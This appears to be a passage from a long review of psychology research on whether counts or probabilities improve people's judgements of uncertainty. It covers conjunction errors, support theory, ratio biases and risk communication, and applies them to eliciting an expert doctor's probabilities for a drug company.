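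The experiments give good evidence that natural frequencies help because they shorten the calculation and show which groups are subsets of others, but little evidence that the mind specifically needs counts. The evolutionary account may still be right about learning from experience, but written problems are a poor test of it.

### Joint probabilities and other strategies

If people simply understood counts better than probabilities, natural frequencies should also help with other questions about the same 1,000 women. One such question asks for a joint probability, such as the probability that a woman both has cancer and tests positive. Someone given probabilities has to multiply 0.01 by 0.80 to get 0.8%, while someone given natural frequencies can answer "8 out of 1,000" without multiplying.

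Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss (2024), in *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, asked for all four joint probabilities in problems of this kind, including those for healthy women and negative tests. They presented the information as text, in three kinds of branching diagram, or in a two-by-two table. They found no general advantage for natural frequencies, though these seemed to help in a double tree, a diagram that splits the group first by disease and then also by test result. In the table, people did better with probabilities.

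An earlier study that they summarise shows how large such differences can be:

| Presentation | Joint probability correct | Joint frequency correct |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 16% | 22% |
| Double tree | 16% | 48% |
| Net diagram | 59% | 45% |
| Table with two rows and two columns | 78% | 52% |

The likely reason is that a format helps when it leaves the reader less to calculate. A table of probabilities shows the answer, 0.8%, in one of its cells, while a table of counts shows the 8, which the reader has to pair with the total of 1,000. A tree of probabilities usually doesn't show the 0.8%, so the reader has to multiply the probabilities on two branches to find it. Which format leaves the least to calculate depends on the question.

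This also makes it doubtful that any one format is the natural one for reasoning about uncertainty. Fenwick and colleagues propose that people have several methods, such as counting cases, picturing nested groups, thinking about causes and applying a formula, and that training and experience determine which they can use. Natural frequencies make the easiest methods available to beginners. Experts may also succeed with probabilities, and people in training studies have learned to solve the problems in either format.

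Their proposal explains why a few people always solve the probability versions, but it is so far more a research plan than a tested theory. A list of possible methods can fit almost any result unless researchers can predict which one a person will choose. The students in Regensburg show why this may be hard to predict. They knew more mathematics than most people, and this led half of them to replace an easy calculation with a hard one.

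### What an interviewer can take from this

The people in these experiments received every number they needed, and the researchers marked their calculations. The drug company's doctor has to supply the numbers herself, and nobody knows the right answer. People's ability to work out 8 out of 103 from a paragraph doesn't show that she would judge a response rate better if she expressed it as "29 out of 100" rather than "29%".

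The research applies more directly when the company needs a conditional probability. Suppose a blood marker is more common among patients who respond to the drug, and the company wants to know how likely a patient with the marker is to respond. The interviewer could ask the doctor to think of 1,000 patients. She expects 290 to respond, and thinks 203 of those 290 would have the marker, along with 142 of the other 710. Her beliefs imply that 203 of the 345 patients with the marker, or 59%, would respond.

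But the interviewer could also ask the doctor for three percentages. If she said 29%, 70% and 20%, his computer would reach the same 59%. The main advantage of natural frequencies no longer matters when a computer does the arithmetic. The remaining question is whether the doctor can judge "203 of 290" more accurately than "70%". The experiments didn't test this, because they gave such numbers to every participant.

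Natural frequencies could still help her check the result. She may have thought that a patient with the marker had a 70% chance of responding because she confused this with the share of responders who have the marker. If the interviewer shows her the 203 responders and the 142 other patients side by side, she can see why the figure is lower and decide whether to change one of her three judgements or accept the 59%.

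Natural frequencies are less useful for the imagined-data method. The interviewer could make the updating easy by writing the interviewee's existing knowledge as 6 responders among 20 patients and the imagined result as 6 among 10, so that she only had to add them to get 12 among 30. But the number 20 is what he is trying to find out, and if he supplied it, she would be doing addition instead of reporting her beliefs.

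The results on matching suggest that he should ask in the form in which she already holds the information. If she knows the drug class from published trials that report percentages, she has to convert them to answer a question about 100 patients. If she is thinking of 60 patients she treated herself, she may find it easier to say how many responded and let him do the conversion. This suggestion extrapolates from calculation problems, but it takes no extra effort to try.

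A direct test would show participants a long series of patients, one at a time and without totals, then ask some participants for a count and others for a probability about the same future patients. Both groups would have the same experience and no figures to copy. The overconfidence experiments came closer to this because people relied on their own knowledge, and counts helped much less in them than in the mammogram experiments.

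## Whether counts make probabilities consistent with one another

Nobody knows the right answers to the drug company's questions, but its interviewer can check whether the doctor's answers are consistent with one another. One test is the conjunction rule, under which two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. If the doctor gives a patient a 5% chance of developing a rash, she can't consistently give the same patient an 8% chance of developing both a rash and a headache. The other test is the addition law, under which the probability of getting any one of several outcomes that can't happen together is the sum of their probabilities.

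People often break both rules when they answer in probabilities. They usually break them less often when they answer in counts, but how much less depends on what else is on the page.

### Linda the bank teller

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda, a woman who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

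Tversky and Kahneman thought people were judging how well Linda resembled each type of person. When one group of students ranked eight statements about her by resemblance and others ranked them by probability, the average rankings correlated at 0.98. When participants knew only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule.

The error persisted despite several attempts to remove it. When some students compared the feminist bank teller with a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of them still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When others chose which statement they would bet on for a chance to win $10, 56% made the error.

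Expertise did not prevent the error either. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 physicians to rank patients' possible symptoms by likelihood. One patient had a blood clot in her lungs, which often causes shortness of breath but very rarely partial paralysis. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked the combination of a typical and an untypical symptom as more likely than the untypical symptom alone. Nearly all of those asked said they had not assumed that the single symptom was the patient's only one.

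### Error rates with counts

Tversky and Kahneman also tested counts, eight years before Gigerenzer argued that frequencies could make such errors disappear. Students imagined a health survey of men in British Columbia. Some estimated the percentage who had had a heart attack, and the percentage who were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Of these students, 65% made the error of giving a higher figure for the second group. Others read that the survey covered 100 men and estimated how many belonged to each group, and only 25% made the error. When students also estimated how many men were over 55 before estimating the combination, the error rates fell to 31% with percentages and 11% with counts.

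Both versions asked about the same group of men, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of the effect of the answer's form. Asking about a group did not by itself reduce the error. In another version, students chose the more probable of two statements about one man from the survey, and 58% made the error, no more than with percentages of the whole group. Statistical training helped about as much as counts did. Among advanced students who had taken a statistics course, 28% made the error with percentages.

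In the count version of the Linda problem, participants estimate how many of 100 people who fit her description are bank tellers, and how many are both bank tellers and active in the feminist movement. Klaus Fiedler used this format in 1988 for Linda and several similar problems. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) summarised his results and ran their own experiments with a group of 200 women. They also cited a contrary result by Jones, Jones and Frisch, but could not tell whether that team had asked for counts or percentages.

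| | Errors with probabilities or percentages | Errors with counts |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, health survey | 65% | 25% |
| Same survey, with an extra question about age | 31% | 11% |
| Fiedler, seven problems | 73% | 23% |
| Fiedler, five problems | 70% | 25% |
| Hertwig and Gigerenzer, Linda | 82–88% | 0% and 13% |
| Jones and colleagues, two problems | 85% | 81% |

The gap in Hertwig and Gigerenzer's row is larger than counts alone would produce, because their participants ranked the statements by probability but estimated the counts. People make fewer conjunction errors when they estimate than when they rank. Hertwig and Gigerenzer put this difference at about 30 percentage points, nearly half of the usual gap between the two versions of the Linda problem.

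### What people take "probability" to mean

They attributed much of the rest to the word "probability". In everyday speech, "probable" can mean plausible. A reader may also assume that the researcher described Linda for a reason, and so look for a meaning of "probable" that makes the description relevant. "Bank teller and feminist" gives a more plausible account of her than "bank teller".

To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students to explain "probability" to an imaginary person who did not know the word. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical, compared with 54 of the 55 that 20 other students gave for "frequency". In another experiment, students rated how typical Linda was of each group before judging probabilities, so the description had already been put to use. This cut errors from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who were thinking aloud.

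Tversky and Kahneman had explained the effect of counts differently. They thought that mentioning a number of individual cases helps people see that one group lies inside another, which is also the nested-sets explanation of natural frequencies. Hertwig and Gigerenzer compared the two explanations by giving about 24 students each of these versions:

| Description | Question | Errors |
|---|---|---|
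| 200 women who share Linda's features | How many of the 200? | 13% |
| Linda alone, then 200 women like her | How many of the 200? | 20% |
| Linda alone, then women like her, with no number given | How many of these women? | 16% |
| 200 women, one of whom, Linda, is chosen by chance | How probable is it that Linda is? | 67% |

Leaving out the size of the group made little difference, and most people still made the error when a group was added to the probability version. Hertwig and Gigerenzer concluded that the wording of the question was decisive. However, the first three questions are about many women and the last is about one, so the subject changed along with the wording. A person counting "these women" can also picture a group, whether or not she knows its size.

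The ambiguity of "probability" can't explain the health survey results, because neither version used the word. Hertwig and Gigerenzer classify "percentage" as a mathematical term, yet errors fell from 65% to 25% when counts replaced percentages. The ambiguity of "probability" may therefore contribute to the Linda error, but counts must also help in some other way.

### A joint test by opponents

In all these experiments, the same person judged both the single group and the combination. Kahneman and Tversky argued that seeing both questions gives people a chance to notice the rule, and that counts make it easier to notice. To find out whether counts change the judgements themselves, researchers have to ask different people each question.

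In one of the 1983 tests, some students estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would find in four pages of a novel, and others estimated how many seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter they would find. Every word of the first kind is also of the second kind, but the median estimates were 13.4 for words ending in "ing", which come to mind more easily, and 4.7 for words with "n" as the sixth letter.

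In 1996 Kahneman and Tversky tried the same approach with Linda. Most people who estimated both counts obeyed the rule. But when separate groups each estimated one count, the average estimate was higher for "bank tellers and active feminists" than for "bank tellers".

Ralph Hertwig objected that "and" can join two groups as well as pick out their overlap. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party does not mean only colleagues who are friends. He repeated the test in Munich with 30 students per group, who imagined 1,000 women like Linda. On average, they estimated 132 bank tellers and 337 "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

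Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to settle the matter with experiments they designed together, while Barbara Mellers arbitrated and collected the data. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, call this an adversarial collaboration. Both men expected the error to disappear with "bank tellers who are feminists", but they disagreed about "bank tellers and are feminists". Hertwig predicted no error because the extra verb rules out the wider meaning of "and". Kahneman predicted that the error would remain and would also appear with "feminist bank tellers", which contains no "and".

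Each participant saw only one of the critical descriptions and estimated how many of 100 people like Linda it fitted. In the first experiment, with about 108 students per group, everyone also estimated the number of high school teachers. Hertwig suspected that this extra item influenced the answers, so he proposed a second experiment without it, with about 96 students per group. Kahneman suspected that judging one item alone made people unusually analytical, so he proposed a third, in which about 40 students per group ranked the critical item among five others, such as psychiatric social workers, before estimating all six.

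| Average estimate out of 100 | One extra item | No extra items | Five extra items, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

Both men were wrong about "who are" in the first experiment, where it produced the error, as did "and" and "and are". "Feminist bank tellers" averaged 32.3 and also produced the error, as Kahneman had predicted. Only "feminists who are bank tellers", which averaged 27.6, did not. Without extra items, the error remained for "and" but disappeared for the two clearer wordings. With five extra items, it returned for "and are".

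A second character, James, was a rebellious dropout from a family of artists, and the critical group was people who were both Republicans and artists. No wording produced the error for him in the first experiment, perhaps because the extra item, "unemployed", had reduced the gap between the estimates for artists and Republicans. In the other two experiments, James's results followed the same pattern as Linda's.

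Hertwig and Kahneman agreed that extra items lead people to compare items, which makes the error more likely, but they disagreed about why. Kahneman thought comparing items encourages people to picture a typical feminist bank teller and judge how well Linda matches her, whereas a single item lets them reason about the words. In his view, the first and third experiments conclusively refuted the explanation based on an ambiguous "and", since "and are" had done no better.

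Hertwig accepted that ambiguity mattered less in those two experiments, but thought that it explained the second well. He also blamed the choice of extra items. Between the second and third experiments, the estimate for bank tellers fell from 21.4 to 14.3, while the estimate for bank tellers who "are feminists" hardly changed. He argued that the error returned because the extra items had lowered the estimate for bank tellers, and that a researcher could make the error appear or disappear by choosing different items. This comparison is less certain because the students in the two experiments came from different universities.

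Even the result that most favours counts shows only weak consistency. Without extra items, one group estimated that about 21 of the 100 women were bank tellers, and another estimated that about 22 were feminist bank tellers. Both estimates could be right only if practically every bank teller were a feminist. The conjunction rule allows this, but few people would believe it, and a third group estimated that only 48 of the 100 women were feminists.

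Kahneman suggested asking participants directly how they understood "and". Katya Tentori, Nicolao Bonini and Daniel Osherson later did so, using both probabilities and frequencies. Most participants took "and" to mean the overlap, and they still made the error. In 2021 Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated and extended the joint study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. According to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, they found the error for Linda but not for James, and found no support for the idea that ambiguity causes the error.

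### Naming the parts of an event

People break the addition law for a related reason. In probability theory, an event has the same probability however someone describes it. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) instead assigns probabilities to descriptions. Each description A has a support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. When a person compares A with an alternative B, the judged probability of A is

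s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The theory's main claim is that naming the cases a description covers, called unpacking, usually increases its support. "Death from natural causes" brings less to mind than "death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause", though they mean the same thing. Judging each case separately increases the total support further.

Suppose that a patient on the new drug can get better, stay the same or get worse, and that each outcome has a support of 1 when the interviewer names it. "Does not get better" covers two of these outcomes, but because it names neither, its support is only 1.5. When asked about getting better, the doctor weighs 1 against 1.5 and answers 1/2.5, or 40%. She answers 40% for each of the other two outcomes in the same way, so her three probabilities add up to 120%. She would give "does not get better" a probability of 1.5/2.5, or 60%. This and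 her 40% for getting better add up to 100%, but 60% is less than the 80% she gives in total to staying the same and getting worse.

The same theory explains why checking that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% is a poor test of consistency. The theory predicts that they will for any pair of opposites, and they do in the example. The inconsistency appears only when the interviewer asks about three or more outcomes.

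Tversky and Koehler found that judgements of an event's parts exceed the judgement of the whole by more when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. Asking for counts or percentages of a group therefore reduces the problem but does not always eliminate it. *Support Theory* also addresses the objection that people take the mention of a case as a hint that it is common. Participants took the last digit of their own telephone number and estimated the percentage of couples with that many children. They knew that the digit was arbitrary, but the percentages for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

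People make the same error about their own lives. *Subadditivity in Memory for Personal Events* reports that people's estimates of how often specific events had happened to them could add up to more than their estimate for the broader category, even when those events covered only part of the category and should have added up to less.

Unpacking a description doesn't always raise the probability people give. Wisniewski and two co-authors found that naming atypical cases lowered it. They suggest that people understand a broad description mainly through its typical cases. Someone judging the probability of death from natural causes may already be thinking of heart disease, and mentioning a rare illness could draw attention to something less likely. An interviewer therefore can't correct for unpacking by assuming that longer descriptions always produce higher answers.

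### What a fixed set of counters guarantees

With 100 counters, the doctor could not give three outcomes 40% each, but the fixed total does not determine how she should divide the counters. If the interviewer offered boxes for "gets better" and "does not get better", the supports of 1 and 1.5 would lead her to put 40 counters in the "gets better" box. If he offered separate boxes for all three outcomes, their equal supports would lead her to put about 33 in that box. Each division is coherent, but the two give different probabilities for the same event. Partition dependence, the tendency towards an even spread across whatever ranges the interviewer offers, produces the same kind of shift.

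If the named outcomes don't cover everything, the total is meaningless without a box for "any other outcome". People are likely to put too few counters in that box because it doesn't list specific outcomes. If the company asks why patients might stop taking the drug and names only side effects and cost, the doctor may put too few counters in the last box because she has not thought of forgetfulness or recovery.

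The interviewer can also use counters to enforce the conjunction rule. He could draw four boxes, for patients with both a rash and a headache, only a rash, only a headache, or neither. Suppose the doctor places 8, 4, 22 and 66 counters in them. He adds 8 and 4 to get 12 patients with a rash, a total that cannot be smaller than the number with both. But if he had asked her about rashes alone, she might have said 5. The layout hides that disagreement and doesn't show whether 5 or 12 is closer to what she believes.

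Dividing up a fixed total may even encourage the comparisons that produce conjunction errors. Mellers and colleagues never told participants that their answers should add up to 100, and the answers didn't need to, since many women are neither bank tellers nor high school teachers. About two thirds of the participants in the first experiment still gave answers that added up to 100, compared with a third of Hertwig's students in Munich. The error was more common among people whose answers added up to 100, but they chose to answer that way and may have differed from the rest in other respects.

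An interviewer who uses counters can still detect such conflicts by asking a few questions about the same events separately, preferably before the doctor sees the boxes. If the doctor says that 5 patients in 100 will have a rash and later places 12 counters in the two rash boxes, the interviewer can show her both figures and ask which cases she was thinking of each time.

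## Errors that counts bring with them

The doctor's answer that 5 patients in 100 will get a rash may be read by the company's directors or by patients deciding whether to take the drug. They may worry more about "5 in 100" than about "5%", although the two are equal. The doctor may also give a different figure when she answers in counts, and if she has too few counters, she may be unable to give the figure she has in mind.

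### Neglecting the size of the group

Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994), in *Conflict between intuitive and rational processing*, offered people $1 whenever they drew a red jelly bean, and let them choose between two bowls. One bowl held 10 beans, 1 of them red, and the other held 100 beans, 9 of them red. The smaller bowl gave a 10% chance of winning and the larger bowl only 9%, but 61% of people preferred the larger one, according to *Innumeracy and incentives*, a later paper on the same mistake. When the larger bowl had only 7 red beans, 40% still preferred it. People knew that the smaller bowl offered better odds, but felt more likely to win when there were more red beans.

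Mistakenly choosing 9 in 100 over 1 in 10 cost an average of only one cent per draw, and choosing 7 in 100 cost three cents.

Psychologists call this denominator neglect, because people attend to the first number in a ratio and give too little weight to the second. It also affects how people compare equal ratios. *Methodological approach to ratio bias* describes people judging an unlikely event as less likely when its chance is given as 1 in 20 than when it is given as 10 in 200, a pattern called ratio bias.

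The same neglect can make people rank risks in the wrong order. In 1997 Kimihiko Yamagishi gave people the death rates for well-known causes of death, sometimes per 100 people and sometimes per 10,000. They rated the risks higher when the rates were per 10,000. According to *How to make a risk seem riskier*, they even considered cancer riskier when told it killed 1,286 people in 10,000 than when told it killed 24.14 in 100, although the second rate is nearly twice the first. The decimal may have contributed, since a fraction of a person is hard to picture.

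Small changes in group size may not matter much. *Frequency or total number* (2022) compared equivalent ways of stating how common COVID-19 was. People seemed to sort group sizes into broad bands, such as up to 1,000 and from 10,000 to 100,000, and perceived a difference in risk only between bands. If so, the directors would react similarly to 5 in 100 and 50 in 1,000, but might be more alarmed by 500 in 10,000.

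### The "1 in X" effect

In 2011 Stefania Pighin and colleagues found that people judge "1 in 20" to be more likely than "5 in 100", the opposite of what would happen if they attended only to the first number. They named this the 1-in-X effect. Researchers have since observed it in several languages and populations, though its size varies, as Pighin (2023) acknowledges. In one set of five replications, three showed no statistically significant difference, and people who were good with numbers were no less prone to the effect than others.

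Part of the variation comes from how people answer. In *1-in-X bias*, 975 adults in five experiments judged the risk of catching a disease. When they chose among verbal descriptions of probability, the "1 in X" wording raised their judgements by 0.63 of a standard deviation, a fairly large effect. In the four experiments where they answered with numbers, the difference was only 0.18. The wording seems to affect how large a risk feels more than the number people give it. The numerical answers were about five percentage points too high on average, whichever kind of ratio people had read.

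*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021) reports a larger comparison, from a survey of 2,500 people. Participants read five risks of dying from the disease, between 0.1% and 20%, and placed each on a line from "very low risk" to "very high risk", which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. For the four risks of 1% or more, the average ratings differed from those for percentages by roughly these amounts:

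| Form of the number | Example | Rating compared with a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Out of 100 | 5 in 100 | 10 points higher |
| Out of 1,000 | 50 in 1,000 | 13 points higher |
| "1 in X" | 1 in 20 | 30 points higher |

A 5% risk has no correct place on such a line, so the gaps show that people react inconsistently but not whether counts make the risk seem too large or percentages make it seem too small. Yamagishi's participants made a clearer error when they rated a smaller risk above a larger one.

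Nobody has fully explained why "1 in X" has this effect. Savadori and Pighin (2025), in *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication*, found that people considered such ratios easier to visualise and could more easily think of examples. But they didn't think of the examples any faster, and the effect appeared for both COVID-19 and anaplasmosis, a much less familiar infection. Each of these tests had fewer than 200 participants, so they could have missed modest differences.

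### Picturing the people in a count

Mental pictures may matter most when the count is of dangerous people. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, studied forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess patients for courts and secure hospitals. In one comparison, the clinicians decided whether to discharge a patient whose risk someone else had estimated. Of those told that 20 of every 100 patients like him would commit a violent act, 41% would have refused to discharge him, compared with 21% of those told that patients like him had a 20% chance of committing one.

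Slovic and colleagues attributed the difference to frightening images. A clinician who reads "20 of every 100 patients" may picture 20 people attacking someone, while one who reads "a 20% chance" may picture one man, who will probably do nothing. If clinicians judge the danger by how the picture makes them feel, they will be more cautious after reading the count, although the other 80 patients are harmless.

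If this is right, other ways of making violence easier to picture should have the same effect. *Communicating Violence Risk* (2002) tested this with 226 clinical psychologists by varying the form of the number and how vividly the text described the violence. Counts and vivid descriptions both made decisions more cautious, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities. In a later dissertation, *Communicating violence risk*, 403 American judges read about patients who might need compulsory treatment. The judges were no stricter after reading counts than after reading probabilities or categories such as "high risk".

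*Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (Kube, Kelley and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 244 people read about four fictional medicines and estimated their own risk of a side effect. Counts led to higher estimates than percentages for three of the medicines. The researchers found no sign that this depended on whether people read the chance of having the side effect ("1 in 100") or of avoiding it ("99 in 100"). Picturing 99 healthy people ought to be reassuring, which is another reason to doubt that images of the people in the count explain the higher estimates. However, a study of this size could have missed a moderate difference between the two wordings.

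Jonathan Koehler and Laura Macchi proposed in 2004 that judgements of probability depend on whether people can easily think of examples of the event, a theory they called exemplar cuing. They gave mock jurors written murder cases in which the defendant's DNA matched the evidence and he claimed the match was a coincidence. Jurors took his claim more seriously when the wording of the DNA statistic made it easy to imagine other people who would match.

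Suppose one person in a million would match a DNA profile. In a country of 60 million, a juror can imagine about 60 such people, but in a town of 500 there is probably nobody else to imagine. The theory also predicts that "1 in 1,000" will affect judgements more than "0.1 in 100", because only the first mentions a whole person. On this account, counts make a rare event seem more likely only when they bring an example to mind.

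Examples can affect the doctor's own estimates too. If she once treated a patient whose liver failed, she may overestimate how often this happens, whether she gives a count or a percentage. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how often various causes kill. Although they were estimating frequencies, people overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also exaggerated particular causes, even after the researchers accounted for how common those causes were.

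### Lower answers in counts

Slovic and colleagues also asked clinicians to judge risks themselves. They mailed summaries of psychiatric cases to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, and the 409 who replied judged how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. On average, clinicians gave lower likelihoods when they answered in counts than in probabilities. But when a count and a probability expressed the same likelihood, clinicians who had given the count rated the patient as a higher risk.

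These two findings are consistent. If "20 in 100" feels more dangerous than "20%", a clinician can express the same worry with a smaller count. She might choose 20% on the percentage scale but 12 in 100 on the count scale. Another clinician who reads "12 in 100" may feel about as worried as she did. But the drug company's analyst puts her answer into a formula that treats it as 0.12, regardless of how worried she was.

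Members of the public showed the same pattern in the COVID-19 survey. Participants read descriptions of five fictional people and estimated each one's risk of dying if infected. Their estimates were highest as percentages, lower as counts out of 100 and lowest as counts out of 1,000. The format accounted for 6% to 14% of the variation in the estimates, and its effect was larger for the fictional people with more risk factors. Price's students also gave lower figures when they answered in counts. But neither the clinicians' answers nor the survey shows that the lower figures are more accurate about violence or disease.

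### Rare events and too few counters

Suppose the doctor thinks the drug will cause a dangerous liver reaction in 1 patient in 1,000. The interviewer gives her 20 counters, each standing for a 5% chance, and a box for this reaction. If she leaves the box empty, she records a probability of zero. If she puts in one counter, she records a probability 50 times as high as the one she believes. Among 100,000 patients, she expects 100 reactions, but the company would expect either none or 5,000. With 100 counters, each standing for a 1% chance, it would expect either none or 1,000.

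An answer of zero is especially damaging because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability by a number that reflects the new evidence, so a prior of zero stays zero. If the company treated her empty box as a true zero, no later reports of liver damage could change its estimate.

A count can produce a false zero even when the doctor answers perfectly. If the interviewer asks how many of the next 100 patients will have the reaction, her best single guess is zero. By the formula for guessing an exact count, zero is the best guess whenever the probability is below 1/101, or about 1%. If the interviewer divides her answer by 100, he will wrongly record a probability of zero. He could instead ask about 10,000 patients, of whom she would expect 10 to have the reaction.

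A finer scale, however, can change answers about events that are not rare. In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* (1995), Slovic and Monahan asked 191 young adults, mostly students, and 137 forensic clinicians to read descriptions of psychiatric patients and judge how likely each patient was to harm someone within three years. One scale ran from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. The other added options such as 1 in 1,000, 1%, 2% and 5%, and put everything above 40% into a single option.

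| | Steps of 10 points | Extra options for small risks |
|---|---|---|
| Young adults' average probability | 44% | 12% |
| Clinicians' average probability | 41% | 19% |
| Young adults' answers of 10% or less | 11% | 68% |
| Clinicians' answers of 10% or less | 20% | 49% |
| Patients whom clinicians called dangerous | 33% | 33% |

Both groups ranked the patients in almost the same order on either scale. They seem to have treated the options as positions from low to high and paid little attention to the numbers. The typical young adult began to call patients dangerous at 60% on the first scale and 20% on the second, which were both about 60% of the way up their scales. The clinicians gave one patient an average probability of 52% on the first scale and 27% on the second, a difference that could matter in court.

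Because the second scale also merged the high probabilities, the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from the extra small options. But the result resembles how uneven ranges influence people who place counters. In the later surveys, the finer scale still lowered clinicians' answers when they judged counts, and when they had been taught to make such judgements.

### Larger groups, "1 in ..." answers and logarithmic scales

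If the interviewer asks about a larger group, the doctor can express smaller probabilities, such as distinguishing a risk of 1 in 10,000 from a risk of 10 in 10,000. But larger groups may themselves lower people's answers, as they did in the COVID-19 survey, and they can be hard to imagine. In interviews for that project, half of the 14 people who discussed counts found them hard to understand. One complained that a scale of counts was "just all zeros everywhere".

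He could instead ask her to complete the phrase "1 in ...". She could then write 1,000 or 1,000,000 without needing a new scale. The format is awkward for common events, since whole numbers allow no answer between 1 in 2 (50%) and 1 in 3 (33%). A larger number also means a smaller risk, which makes comparisons harder.

This reversal can mislead an analyst who combines experts' answers. If one doctor says 1 in 10 and another says 1 in 1,000, their average probability is about 5%, or 1 in 20. Averaging 10 and 1,000 instead gives 1 in 505, a risk about 25 times smaller. The analyst should therefore convert the answers to probabilities before averaging them. The directors should also be shown probabilities, since "1 in X" produced the strongest reactions in the survey.

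On a logarithmic scale, steps of equal length multiply the probability by the same factor, such as ten. Suppose the doctor marks her answer on a line 10 centimetres long. If the line runs evenly from 0 to 100%, a risk of 1 in 1,000 lies a tenth of a millimetre from the end. If it runs logarithmically from 1 in 10,000 to certainty, the same risk lies 2.5 centimetres from the end, where she can easily mark it. But 50% and 100% are then less than a centimetre apart, and zero cannot be shown on the line.

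In the COVID-19 interviews, 21 of 29 people, including some health professionals, were also confused by a logarithmic scale or thought it unfair. One objected, "The 12% has been manipulated to look higher!" The interviewees were reading a risk that somebody else had marked on the scale, so an expert who had practised giving her own answers on it might find it easier.

None of these studies compared the three remedies on rare events with known probabilities, so the choice depends mainly on the expert and the event. For the liver reaction, a separate "1 in ..." question seems sensible because it leaves the counters for reasonably likely outcomes. Slovic and Monahan suggested marking the scale with familiar events whose frequencies everyone agrees on. The doctor could then judge whether the reaction is more or less common than a known side effect of an older drug.

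### Rounding and "fifty-fifty"

Asking directly for a percentage also leads to rounding. People usually round to a multiple of 5 or 10, so a doctor who believes a risk is 2% may say 0 or 5%, just as she would have to with 20 counters. The response scale can also force rounding. Kube and colleagues told people about side effects with risks of 0.1% and 0.01% but accepted answers only in whole percentages, so nobody could report either figure exactly. This coarse scale may partly explain why the choice between counts and percentages made no detectable difference for the rarest side effect.

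Some people also answer "50%" when they mean "I don't know". They may be thinking of the phrase "fifty-fifty", which can express ignorance without implying that the two outcomes are equally likely. Suppose 80 of 100 doctors believe the risk of a side effect is 5%, while the other 20 have no idea and write 50%. The average answer is then 14%, although every doctor who had an estimate put the risk at 5%.

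Counts may discourage answers of 50%, as they seemed to among Schlag and Tremewan's participants, but a better percentage question can also help. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared typing a percentage with marking a line from 0% to 100%, and with marking a similar line that showed a magnifier when clicked. Both lines produced fewer answers of 0%, 50% and 100% than typing did, especially among people who were less at ease with numbers. Answers given on the lines also seemed to match people's health behaviour and outcomes slightly better.

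Feelings can also affect answers to direct questions. Windschitl warns that some people may treat a probability scale as a scale of concern. Someone might give a hazard a probability of 0.6 because it worries her more than other hazards, even though she thinks it is unlikely to happen. The clinicians may similarly have chosen a count to match their worry.

Readers can also misunderstand percentages, particularly when they lose track of what the percentage refers to. In the COVID-19 interviews, some people who read that 75% of the population had a higher risk than they did thought their own risk was 75%. A count that named the group, such as "75 of every 100 people have a higher risk than you", might make that mistake less likely, but the researchers did not test such a count.

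## What expert-elicitation practice does with these formats

The drug company needs only a few numbers from its doctor, but a computer model of a disease may need thousands. A format that works for one quantity may take too long or exhaust the experts at that scale. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 1999) describes a project that abandoned all three formats it tried, including imagined groups of 100 patients.

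### A thousand probabilities from two cancer specialists

Van der Gaag and colleagues were building a model to help choose treatments for patients with oesophageal cancer at the Netherlands Cancer Institute, which treated about 100 such patients a year. The model linked facts such as a tumour's shape, its length and how deeply it had grown into the oesophageal wall. It needed almost 3,000 probabilities, because each fact required probabilities under every combination of the facts that influenced it. About 1,000 of these were for the part of the model that described the tumour and its spread. The team found almost nothing usable in published studies or patient records, so they turned to two cancer specialists, who had little experience of putting their knowledge into numbers.

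In one format, the specialists marked probabilities on a horizontal line labelled 0, 0.5 and 1. They found the mathematical notation in the questions difficult, and the line gave them little guidance. They also had to mark several probabilities on the same line, and tended to space the marks neatly.

In another format, the specialists had to imagine 100 patients whose tumours had certain characteristics and say how many would have a further one. They found this demanding, if not impossible, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. If one patient in 20 had a particular combination of characteristics, the institute would take about 20 years to see 100 such patients. Their difficulty in imagining the group doesn't show that they would have struggled to count patients they had actually treated.

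The team also tried lotteries. In a typical version, an expert chooses between winning a prize if a patient has a certain characteristic and winning it with a stated chance, such as 40%. The interviewer changes the chance until the expert finds the two options equally attractive, and takes that chance as her probability that the patient has the characteristic. The specialists often found the lotteries hard to imagine because they involved rare or unethical situations. The procedure was also far too slow for eliciting thousands of probabilities.

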